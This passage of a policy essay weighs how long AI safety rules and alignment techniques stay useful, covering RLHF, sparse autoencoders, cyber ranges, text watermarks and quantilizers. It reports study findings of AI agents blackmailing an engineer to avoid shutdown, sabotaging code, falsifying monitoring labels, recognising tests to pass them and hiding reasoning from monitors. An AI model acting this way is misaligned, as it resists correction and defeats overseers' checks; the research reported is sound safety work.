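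The explanations therefore apply to different measures. Without Biden's order, California would probably have regulated frontier models at some point, but with a different threshold. Without Mythos, the state laws would still exist, but Trump probably would not have signed Executive Order 14409. CAISI's existing agreements made voluntary testing an easy choice once he wanted to act.

### What did not come back

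The greatest loss was mandatory participation at the federal level. Biden's order directed that Commerce "shall require" companies to report, whereas Trump's made participation voluntary, providing that developers "would be able to" take part. The Congressional Research Service warned that the new process could leave gaps if major developers declined, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to decline. The June restrictions showed that the government could still force a company to act, but it did so without a published standard and after the models were on the market.

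The states restored some binding requirements on companies, though California's law took effect more than eleven months after Biden's order ended. The state laws improve on the order in several ways. They are statutes, so no governor can revoke them alone. They also require companies to publish their frameworks, which Biden's order did not, and protect employees who report dangers.

SB 53 has no equivalent to other parts of the original order. It lacks the order's separate, lower threshold for biological models, and because it covers only general-purpose models, it would not apply to a specialised model for designing viruses, however much computation that model used. It does not require owners to report large computing clusters. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, but no one has to disclose a planned training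 run. Federal officials, who would have to respond if such a run went badly, no longer have any general right to know about it in advance.

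## Tests of whether alignment techniques survive a change in models

Legislators in California could copy the compute threshold from Biden's order verbatim, but safety researchers often have to rebuild a technique before reusing it because developers have changed the AI systems it was meant for. How much they have to rebuild depends on which features of the older systems the technique relied on.

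### What a technique can depend on

Some techniques depend on a model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts. A detector that reads the activity at one layer of a neural network might have no equivalent layer to read in a system that kept most of its knowledge in a separate memory. Others depend on the training method. Researchers can check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions only if developers train models to reason in writing. Techniques can also depend on a model's ability. A technique that relies on people to judge a model's answers weakens once the answers become too difficult for them to judge.

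Some experiments would make sense for nearly any system that developers can train. For example, researchers can train a model to pursue a hidden goal and then see whether investigators who don't know the goal can find it.

Techniques that look different may share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) considered seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as sudden jumps in ability, models that pretend to be aligned, and tasks where checking an answer is no easier than producing it. The three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods could all fail under the same five conditions. Six of the seven could fail if models generalized incorrectly from alignment training. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it adds to the earlier concern that techniques could become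 obsolete together.

### The case that research on language models will transfer

Researchers developed most current alignment techniques for large language models, which learn first from large amounts of text and other data and are then trained to behave in particular ways. The first AI systems capable of taking control from people might work differently. They might gain new abilities mainly by updating a memory, combine a neural network with explicit symbolic reasoning, or learn to pursue goals before they learn much about the world. In 2026 some alignment researchers argued that much of the research on language models would still help with such systems, as long as they were not vastly more intelligent than people and developers could train them to do specific things.

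Researchers could apply some of the work directly to a new kind of system. A behavioural test needs only a system's inputs and outputs, so they could run existing tests for deception or dangerous abilities without modification. They could also repeat many experiments, such as putting a language model in a training environment where it can cheat and studying how cheating affects the rest of its behaviour.

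The case for transferring interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is more speculative. Many of its methods break a model's activity into components, only a few of which are active at a time. A general-purpose system doesn't need all its knowledge for any one task, so this approach may suit other systems too. Different systems may also represent the world in similar ways because they learn about the same world. If so, researchers might be able to translate the activity of an unfamiliar system into concepts they had already identified in a language model.

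Language models could also help indirectly, because developers will probably use them to build, train and monitor the systems that come next. A trustworthy model could watch the new system for bad behaviour, but one with aims of its own could sabotage the work. Besides avoiding sabotage, a model would need to work hard on problems where people can't easily check the results, and admit when it had failed.

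The researchers who make this case accept several limits. Work on written reasoning would transfer poorly to systems that don't reason in writing. A new kind of system might also generalise differently, in which case a test that reliably identifies language models that flatter users would predict nothing about the new system's behaviour. A system that was better at recognising tests would make every experiment harder to interpret. Better-aligned language models might help developers build a dangerous successor sooner.

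John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has advised people to look for principles that will outlast the present paradigm. Goodhart's law may be one such principle. When people push hard to improve a measure, it stops tracking what they wanted from it. The law is older than modern AI and applies to exam results as well as to rewards in training. A principle like this may last very long, but somebody still has to turn it into a safeguard for a particular system. One objection is that alignment research must bring about a good outcome as well as describe the world, so it needs a plan. Wentworth replies that a plan only has to cover the hard parts, which may consist of understanding.

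The available experiments compare older language models with newer ones, a smaller change than these researchers have in mind. Even so, several techniques became much less useful.

### Training from human feedback since 2017

In 2017 Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an AI system to pursue goals that are hard to write down. People watched pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The system then practised by trial and error (reinforcement learning), while the reward model scored its attempts. The first experiments used simulated robots and Atari games.

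By 2022 OpenAI was using the same steps to make language models follow instructions, which helped turn them into chatbots. The method still worked on text because people can compare two paragraphs in much the same way as two clips. Dung and Mai call it "a default ingredient in many LLM [large language model] pipelines". Companies have commercial reasons to use it because it costs a moderate amount, combines easily with other training and makes models more useful.

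Developers now sometimes have an AI model compare pairs of answers against principles written by people, because human feedback is slow to collect. Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration that this works when the judge is much weaker than the model it judges.

Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, reduced the method's importance in training. Developers give these models a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results instead of a person. In a talk on this change, *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown presented the views of Stephen McAleer, who thinks a little human-feedback training at the end is not enough because a capable model might learn to tell alignment exercises from real work and behave well only in the exercises. McAleer therefore wants alignment training to run throughout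 reinforcement learning and to grow with it.

Brown disagreed with parts of the talk while giving it. Brown thought that more capable models worsen old problems, such as cheating to earn rewards, but don't create a fundamentally different one, and that a weaker model might be able to monitor a stronger one because monitoring is easier. If Brown is right, developers can make a lot of progress by extending their existing methods, whereas McAleer's view implies that any method that doesn't improve with more computing power will fall behind.

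When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the training meant to make them harmless consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this had been enough for chatbots but not for agents, which act through software tools. In tests with fictional scenarios, the agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

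The researchers considered whether some of the training had accidentally encouraged this, but the evidence pointed to gaps in the safety training. In situations unlike those it covered, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, which included science fiction about dangerous AI. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The safety training had become obsolete without a new architecture, because it still worked for conversations but people had started using models for something else.

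Human-feedback training relies on a connection between a model's reward and its users' wishes, which reinforcement learning may also weaken. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. Because the run left out safety training, the experiment can't show how often released models do this. But it gives reason to doubt that a method that works early in reinforcement learning will work as well after much more of it.

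### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a network often seems to respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. It learns to reconstruct the first network's activity by combining a few items from a very long list. Researchers call these items "latents" and hope that each one matches a concept people can understand, such as violence or a question. The method doesn't need labeled examples, so it might find concepts that no one had thought to look for.

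Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind made the method easier for others to study by releasing Gemma Scope, an open collection of autoencoders for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same company, tested whether autoencoders could detect harmful intent in chatbot requests as well as simpler methods could, even when the user had disguised it with a jailbreak. They mainly compared autoencoders with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. The probe learns from labelled examples which weights best separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

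The researchers trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected the autoencoders to do better on these unfamiliar requests, because a detector that used only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

They found the opposite. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, on a scale where 1 means it ranks every harmful request above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. A detector that used a single latent could not fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

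The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One latent separated the two groups well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples included questions. Correcting this probably helped the linear probe too. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simple methods when they looked for accidental patterns of this kind.

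The DeepMind team made autoencoder research a lower priority. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. The team would choose a safety problem, find a measurable task that could stand in for it, and try the simplest methods first, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It regretted spending much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity more accurately without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. It still valued autoencoders for exploration when researchers don't know what they are looking for.

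Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct data well while missing most of its true components. In a later experiment, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true components they knew. Three of the designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the components.

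Even the assumption behind the method is in dispute. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who earlier helped popularise the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata examined the open model Qwen3-32B and judged that about 90 per cent of its neurons had one main function, while only 2 to 4 per cent looked like arbitrary mixtures. This is still a working hypothesis, but if it holds up, researchers may be able to study the neurons directly.

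Autoencoders therefore lost favour for a different reason from chat-based safety training. They disappointed researchers who compared them with good alternatives on models from the same period. The linear probe, an older method that needs less compute, did well in the comparison. Smith and colleagues expected that developers could already use such probes in many practical ways to monitor leading models for unsafe behaviour.

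Other interpretability tools have improved as one would expect if the argument for technical work is right. In 2026 Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. A variant called the R-lens was more accurate. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had combined that improvement with a way to discard noisy data. Their J++ lens identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version and could directly replace the original. They described the results as preliminary but published the code, so others can build on it.

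### Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to close the gap they had found in Claude. Their main tests were fictional scenarios in which a model could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of them.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it reached about 1 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, so a developer who looked only at the original test would have wrongly thought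 the problem almost solved.

Training on conversations quite unlike the test worked better. In them, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice lowered the misbehaviour rate as much as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the model trained on it had the best overall score in the audits. The benefit depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the misbehaviour rate rose to 19 per cent.

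In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at harmlessness, so it was an easier test than long training that rewards finishing difficult tasks. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues still had no systematic evidence on how the methods work as models grow.

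The effect of alignment training may also depend on what a model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of intended values before alignment training. Identical alignment training could then produce different values in two models. A developer who reuses a successful set of training examples on a new model can't assume that it will have the same effect, even if the architecture is the same.

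Repairing an obsolete technique may be getting much easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to correct ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer behavioural audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. In the earlier model of value over time, regular repair can add a lot to a technique's long-run value.

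But the agents worked only on problems that people already knew how to measure. Anthropic also noted that the study had not tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Newer evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for AI monitoring and coached whistleblowers. In December Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May experiments, in which some training generalised well and the most obvious kind did not, but it suggests that success in a few tests had not settled whether alignment training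 would generalise in later models.

### How tests and monitoring wear out

The argument for transfer is right that researchers can run a behavioural test on almost any system, but the test may no longer measure anything useful. The clearest case is when models become good enough to pass every time.

The UK AI Security Institute builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the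 earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). The conditions somewhat favoured the models, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra achieved a perfect score on the institute's most difficult test less than eight months after the test was built.

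Zero Energy can still show when a weaker or more widely available model reaches the same level, and the result itself is valuable evidence of danger. But the institute can no longer use success on the range to tell whether one of the best models is a more dangerous attacker than another, so it needs a harder test for that comparison.

A test of a model's behaviour can stop working in a less obvious way. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour dropped to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern in its internal activity linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse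 autoencoders did no better than this method.

Recognizing the test may not have been the only reason Sonnet 4.5 scored zero. Kutasov and colleagues disclosed that it was one of two released models that Anthropic had trained on cases resembling its blackmail tests. Either way, this kind of failure is more dangerous than the one at the British institute. It is obvious when a model has beaten a cyber range, but a perfect score on an alignment test can mean either that the model behaves well or that the test no longer works.

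Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less dependable. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers who expected other techniques to transfer did not expect this one to, but they were thinking of systems other than language models, and the weakness has begun to appear in language models too. Lindsey gives it as a reason to develop methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Those methods may become more valuable as written reasoning becomes less dependable.

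### Which results have kept their value

| Kind of result | What its usefulness depends on | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental designs | Very little beyond being able to train and observe a system | Researchers can repeat them on new models |
| Linear probes | Access to internal activity and labelled examples | Useful, but each model needs its own |
| Training from human feedback | Answers that people can judge, and practice that resembles real use | A standard ingredient, but chat-based training alone failed to cover agents |
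| Sparse autoencoders | Latents that match the concepts researchers need | Helpful for exploration, disappointing as detectors |
| Training on copies of a test | Real situations that resemble the test | Improved the test score but not separate audits |
| Written reasoning as a warning sign | Models that write down what they are thinking | Becoming less reliable |
| Fixed tests | Models that find them difficult or don't recognise them | Some wore out within months |

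Simple methods and experimental designs have lasted better than finished tools and particular tests, and negative findings have also kept their value. A team that wants to detect harmful requests now knows to try a linear probe first, and a developer has good reason not to trust a perfect score on a test that resembles the training examples. These lessons came from particular models but are likely to apply to others. The selection is too small and uneven to yield a hazard rate, but it is enough to show that some technical results last better than others.

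Architecture also mattered less than one might expect. The systems in these cases were all language models, yet techniques lost value because people used models as agents, because models became more capable, or because someone made a fair comparison. Philosophers of science associate such losses with scientific revolutions, but no revolution occurred here. Anyone who expects current techniques to work until AI changes fundamentally is probably too optimistic.

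The second premise of the argument for technical work is therefore partly right. Later researchers build on earlier results, sometimes within months. But keeping the latest models safe depends on people continually retraining detectors, replacing tests and checking whether good behaviour has carried over. A technique in use has running costs, as a government agency does, and it can lapse if a developer stops paying them, even when the method would still work.

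## Safety techniques that were published but not used

Safety techniques can lapse after developers adopt them, but many are never adopted. Evidence that a developer uses a technique comes from deployment records such as product announcements, support pages and system cards (documents in which developers describe how they trained and tested a model).

A published technique may go unused for at least four reasons. It may not work at scale, because a method that succeeds on a few thousand test questions can fail on millions of real conversations. It may need too much computing power or staff time. It may harm the product by making answers worse or driving customers away. Or the people responsible may not know about it, which is plausible given how much the field publishes. Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety each year, gathered about 800 links for its third review and could spend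 only about two hours on each entry.

More research can help when a technique goes unused because it fails at scale or costs too much, but it helps less when customers dislike the technique. Outsiders have trouble telling which reason applies, because a company that fears losing customers has an incentive to cite technical flaws.

### Watermarks in generated text

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from a list of likely candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", both "grey" and "overcast" are plausible, and the model normally picks between them using a random number. With a watermark, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. A reader sees nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can check whether a passage fits the resulting pattern more closely than chance would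 explain. Longer passages give stronger evidence because they contain more of these choices. Sums and code carry much less of the pattern because they leave the model little choice.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this approach in 2022, while working at OpenAI. In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary promises to the White House that included watermarking, as Bartz and Hu reported in *OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content for safety*. The watermarking pledge covered only audio and visual content, so each company could still decide whether to watermark text.

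OpenAI decided to wait to release its text watermark. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had debated the watermark for about two years and that it had been ready for about one. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an insider who told the newspaper that release was "just a matter of pressing a button".

The *Journal* also described two surveys that OpenAI carried out in April 2023. In one, which Willison (2024) quotes, people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one. In the other, nearly 30 per cent of the ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

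OpenAI gave different reasons in public. It confirmed that the method existed and was highly accurate, even after paraphrasing. But it was "trivial" to get around by translating the text or having another model rewrite it, as The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reported. OpenAI also worried that it could be unfair to people who use AI because English is not their first language. TechSpot suspected that lost sales were part of the explanation.

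Google made the opposite choice, though no law required it to. It has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, and it published the method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* that year. Before that, it had served watermarked answers to some Gemini users, compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with everyone else's, and found no statistically significant difference. That is good evidence that a watermark need not make answers noticeably worse. The test did not measure whether customers would leave because they did not want anyone to detect their use of AI, which was OpenAI's other commercial worry.

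### What the European duty changed

The EU's AI Act has required providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026. An amendment that year gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. According to the law firm Freshfields, it asks for a watermark on ordinary text longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 words. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them.

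Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text and that it was working on adding the watermark to older models. It said it was doing this to comply with the AI Act. The watermark applies worldwide only because Anthropic does not yet have a lasting way to limit it by region.

OpenAI followed on 5 October, and *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* likewise presents the change as a response to the law. The company planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere, business customers using its API can turn the watermark on, but it is off by default. This is close to a natural experiment, because OpenAI has the same method, the same models and much the same commercial concerns inside and outside the EU, but marks text by default only where the law requires it.

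Better technology does not seem to explain the change of mind. OpenAI deployed the new method, textGrain, even though people can evade it quite easily, which the company had given in 2024 as a reason to hold back a watermark. In tests on psychology texts, textGrain caught about 80 per cent of 200-token passages and 95 per cent of 400-token ones, with a target of one false alarm in a hundred. But detection fell to 17 per cent after a quarter of the words had changed, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. These results can't be compared directly with the claims for the older method, because OpenAI never published equivalent tests of it.

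Some users objected to the change. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that a writing tool should not give up "an iota" of clarity or quality to plant hidden clues. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code exempts them (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*).

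Watermarks may do little good even when companies use them. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations apply to use its detector, and in August Anthropic was still working out the details of its own. Ball complains that a company can fully comply with the law while the recipient of a marked message learns nothing from the watermark. Someone planning a disinformation campaign can also use a model that doesn't watermark its output. Watermarking has gone from a shelved project to common practice in about two years, but most of its benefit depends on detectors that the public can't yet use.

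### Quantilizers

Watermarking is a finished tool with an obvious use. Much of the older AI safety literature consists of proposals for how an AI system should make decisions, and these have been adopted much less. The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, is a good example because it comes with a mathematical guarantee.

Quantilization is a response to Goodhart's law, because an AI system that searches less hard for the highest score is less likely to exploit flaws in the measure. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a competent person might take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q* (the top 1% if *q* = 0.01), and picks one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

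This procedure can make any given action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. For any harm *c* that is never negative, the expected harm therefore has a limit:

E[*c*] under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × E[*c*] under the base distribution

If a person would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would cause one at most one time in ten thousand. The idea is attractive because nobody has to know in advance what the disaster looks like.

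The guarantee weakens as the system becomes more useful. Finding a plan that only one person in a million would think of takes a *q* of about one in a million, which raises the limit on the chance of disaster to 100 per cent. Long tasks also weaken it. If an agent discards only the worse half of its options at each step, a harmful sequence of 20 steps can become about a million (2^20) times as likely. The base distribution also has to be safe.

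There is no public sign that any leading developer uses a quantilizer in Taylor's sense. System cards describe training from feedback, filters against misuse and tests for dangerous abilities. Arb Research's review has an entry for the wider family of ideas, which would have AI systems settle for a good enough result instead of the best one. The review estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalent staff across most of the large developers work on improving models' behaviour after their initial training. Companies keep many details of training secret, so one may have tried a quantilizer without disclosing it. But a company that could offer customers a mathematical limit on harm would have good reason to advertise it.

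Developers have used methods similar to quantilizers, generally to get better answers. In 2021 OpenAI built WebGPT, a research model that answered questions by searching the web. The best version, which had learned by imitating people, wrote 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. This selection could not make any answer more than 64 times as likely, so the quantilizer's guarantee applies with *q* = 1/64, although OpenAI's aim was to improve the answers.

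When OpenAI trained models to follow instructions in 2022, it also penalised them for moving too far from an earlier version, to stop them from exploiting flaws in the reward model. Developers can drop this penalty when it gets in the way. In 2025, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a recipe for training reasoning models. They left out the penalty, and argued that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

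Alignment researchers know the idea of quantilizers well, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why they haven't been used. Developers would have to give up some performance for a guarantee that is weakest on long and difficult tasks, the kind they most want agents to do.

### Seat belts and scurvy

Safety techniques went unused long before AI, and two older cases have run for long enough to show what happened afterwards.

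Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other car makers use the patent for free. From 1968, a federal rule required shoulder belts in the front outer seats of new American cars. The belts were effective and cheap, but in 1983 only about 14 per cent of Americans in front seats wore one. New York's law requiring people to wear seat belts took effect in December 1984, and other states followed. National use reached about half by 1990 and about 90 per cent by 2019. The US road safety agency estimates that wearing a belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by 45 per cent, so many people died because of the delay.

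Publicity campaigns and changing habits also contributed to the rise in seat belt use, along with the laws. New Hampshire has never required adults to wear seat belts, yet around three-quarters of people there have worn them in recent years. That is far above the national rate in 1983 but well below the rate in states with laws. The 1968 rule is also a warning for regulators, because requiring cars to have seat belts did very little until states required people to wear them. The European watermarks have a similar weakness as long as few people can use a detector.

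James Lind published an effective treatment for scurvy decades before the Royal Navy adopted it. In 1747 Lind, a naval surgeon, divided twelve sick sailors into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who received oranges and lemons recovered fastest. He published the result in 1753, but he did not emphasize it in his long treatise, and he recommended a boiled concentrate of the juice that had lost much of its strength. The Royal Navy did not begin issuing lemon juice to the whole fleet until 1795. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two in 1806.

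In the 1860s the Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. People thought the two fruits were much the same, but the lime juice protected against scurvy only about a quarter as well, and storage and processing weakened it further. Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors were eating fresh food more often. Then about half of the roughly 120 men on the British Arctic expedition of 1875 got scurvy. Some doctors concluded that citrus juice had never worked and blamed tainted meat instead.

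Lind's treatise was still in libraries, and nobody had revoked the Navy's order to issue juice. Sailors lost their protection from scurvy because nobody knew which ingredient mattered or could tell that the substitute lacked it. A developer could make the same mistake by replacing a safety test with a cheaper one under the same name.

### Techniques that developers adopted without a rule

Training from human feedback is the clearest case of voluntary adoption in AI. When OpenAI applied it to language models in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. That gave companies a reason to use the method regardless of its effect on safety. Some researchers now look for more methods like this. Arb Research describes a search for "negative alignment taxes", techniques that make a model both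 safer and more capable.

A company may adopt a safety technique that does not improve its product if the technique costs almost nothing. OpenAI began attaching signed records of origin to DALL·E 3 images in early 2024 and added Google's invisible watermark to its images in May 2026, both before the European duty applied. OpenAI acknowledges that people can remove the records, or lose them by taking a screenshot. The company was much quicker to mark images than text, probably because fewer customers mind marked images.

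These examples are the best support for the technical side of the argument because they did not depend on any government. However, companies tend to adopt techniques that please their customers, while the worst dangers of advanced AI fall largely on other people. Even a model that users like better might still deceive them. Companies also have their own reasons to invent techniques that improve their products. A safety researcher who develops one may only bring it forward by a few years, much as the winners of a close referendum often pass a law that would have come later anyway, though those years could matter a great deal if the danger is near.

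### When use depends on a rule

Repealing a law can quickly end the use of a technique that a developer runs only because the law requires it. For text watermarks, the loss would vary by company. Without the European requirement, OpenAI could switch its watermark off. Anthropic would probably switch its watermark off too, or at least limit it, since it cites the law as its reason and is already looking at ways to restrict the watermark by region. Google would probably keep using its watermark, because it started two years before the law required it to.

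A technique that depends on a rule is less durable than the rule, because either one can fail. In the model of value over time, their hazard rates add up. A rule with a rate of 0.3 a year and a technique with a rate of 0.1 have a combined rate of 0.4, so the technique stays in use for two and a half years on average. Over five years it is worth 2.16, compared with 2.59 for the rule itself and 3.93 for a technique that needs no rule.

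Repeals of motorcycle helmet laws in some American states directly test whether people keep using a safety measure once it is no longer required. Arkansas and Texas stopped requiring every rider to wear a helmet in 1997, when about 97 per cent did. By the following May, helmet use had fallen to 52 per cent in Arkansas and 66 per cent in Texas. Many riders still wore helmets, but much of the protection was lost within a year, although the helmets were as good as before. A company might also keep using a safety technique after a repeal, especially if it has already paid for the engineering, but this is less likely if the technique keeps driving customers away.

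Policy also depends on technical work, because European legislators could not have required a watermark that nobody knew how to make. In May, a study for the European Commission (2026) assessed existing methods for marking text and called them "promising". Anthropic could comply by adapting SynthID-Text because its competitor Google had published a full description two years earlier. OpenAI's method had been ready for longer, but nobody else could use it while OpenAI kept it secret.

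## The case for AI rules that are easy to reverse

Durability, which the argument for technical work treats as a merit, makes a mistake worse. People who write AI rules can easily get them wrong, because they have to guess how systems that don't exist yet will behave. Some writers therefore count easy repeal as a merit. Two older lines of thought, one about controlling technology and the other about preserving wild land, support this view.

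### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Croy repeats Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 manufacturers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could have predicted the effects of air pollution or leaded petrol. Later generations could measure those effects but had great difficulty controlling them. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) argues that the problem is worse for AI, because companies keep deploying it in critical infrastructure, where people may notice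 a mistake only after serious harm.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct rather than relying on better forecasts, which he did not expect to solve the dilemma. People can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little harm in the meantime, and fixing it costs little. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists his examples of decisions that were hard to correct, including high-rise housing, nuclear power and the space shuttle. These projects took years to build, came in large units and needed a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure, so correcting errors was slow and expensive. Collingridge also thought that competition made correction harder, because firms or countries racing to improve one technology stop exploring others.

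This advice applies to AI companies as well as governments. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A follower of Collingridge might therefore accept light rules for hosted models but want strict rules for downloadable ones.

Croy objects that keeping a decision correctable costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend without some forecast of how serious mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. The objection is weaker for AI because governments already have a rough list of the dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. They disagree mostly about how likely and how large these dangers are, and economists have a way to handle that kind of uncertainty.

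### What it is worth to be able to repeal a rule

*Option value* is the extra worth of a choice that people can change once they know more. Arrow and Fisher gave the classic treatment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area. People can put off flooding a valley for a reservoir, but they can't restore the valley once they have flooded it. When they may learn more about the valley's value, leaving it alone for now is worth more than present estimates alone would suggest. The OECD gives three conditions for this extra value: uncertainty, an irreversible action and an opportunity to learn.

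Suppose, for example, that an AI rule causes a loss of 4 in each of two periods. There is a 0.3 probability that AI is dangerous, in which case the rule also prevents a loss of 10 in each period. Everyone learns whether AI is dangerous after the first period. Having no rule counts as 0.

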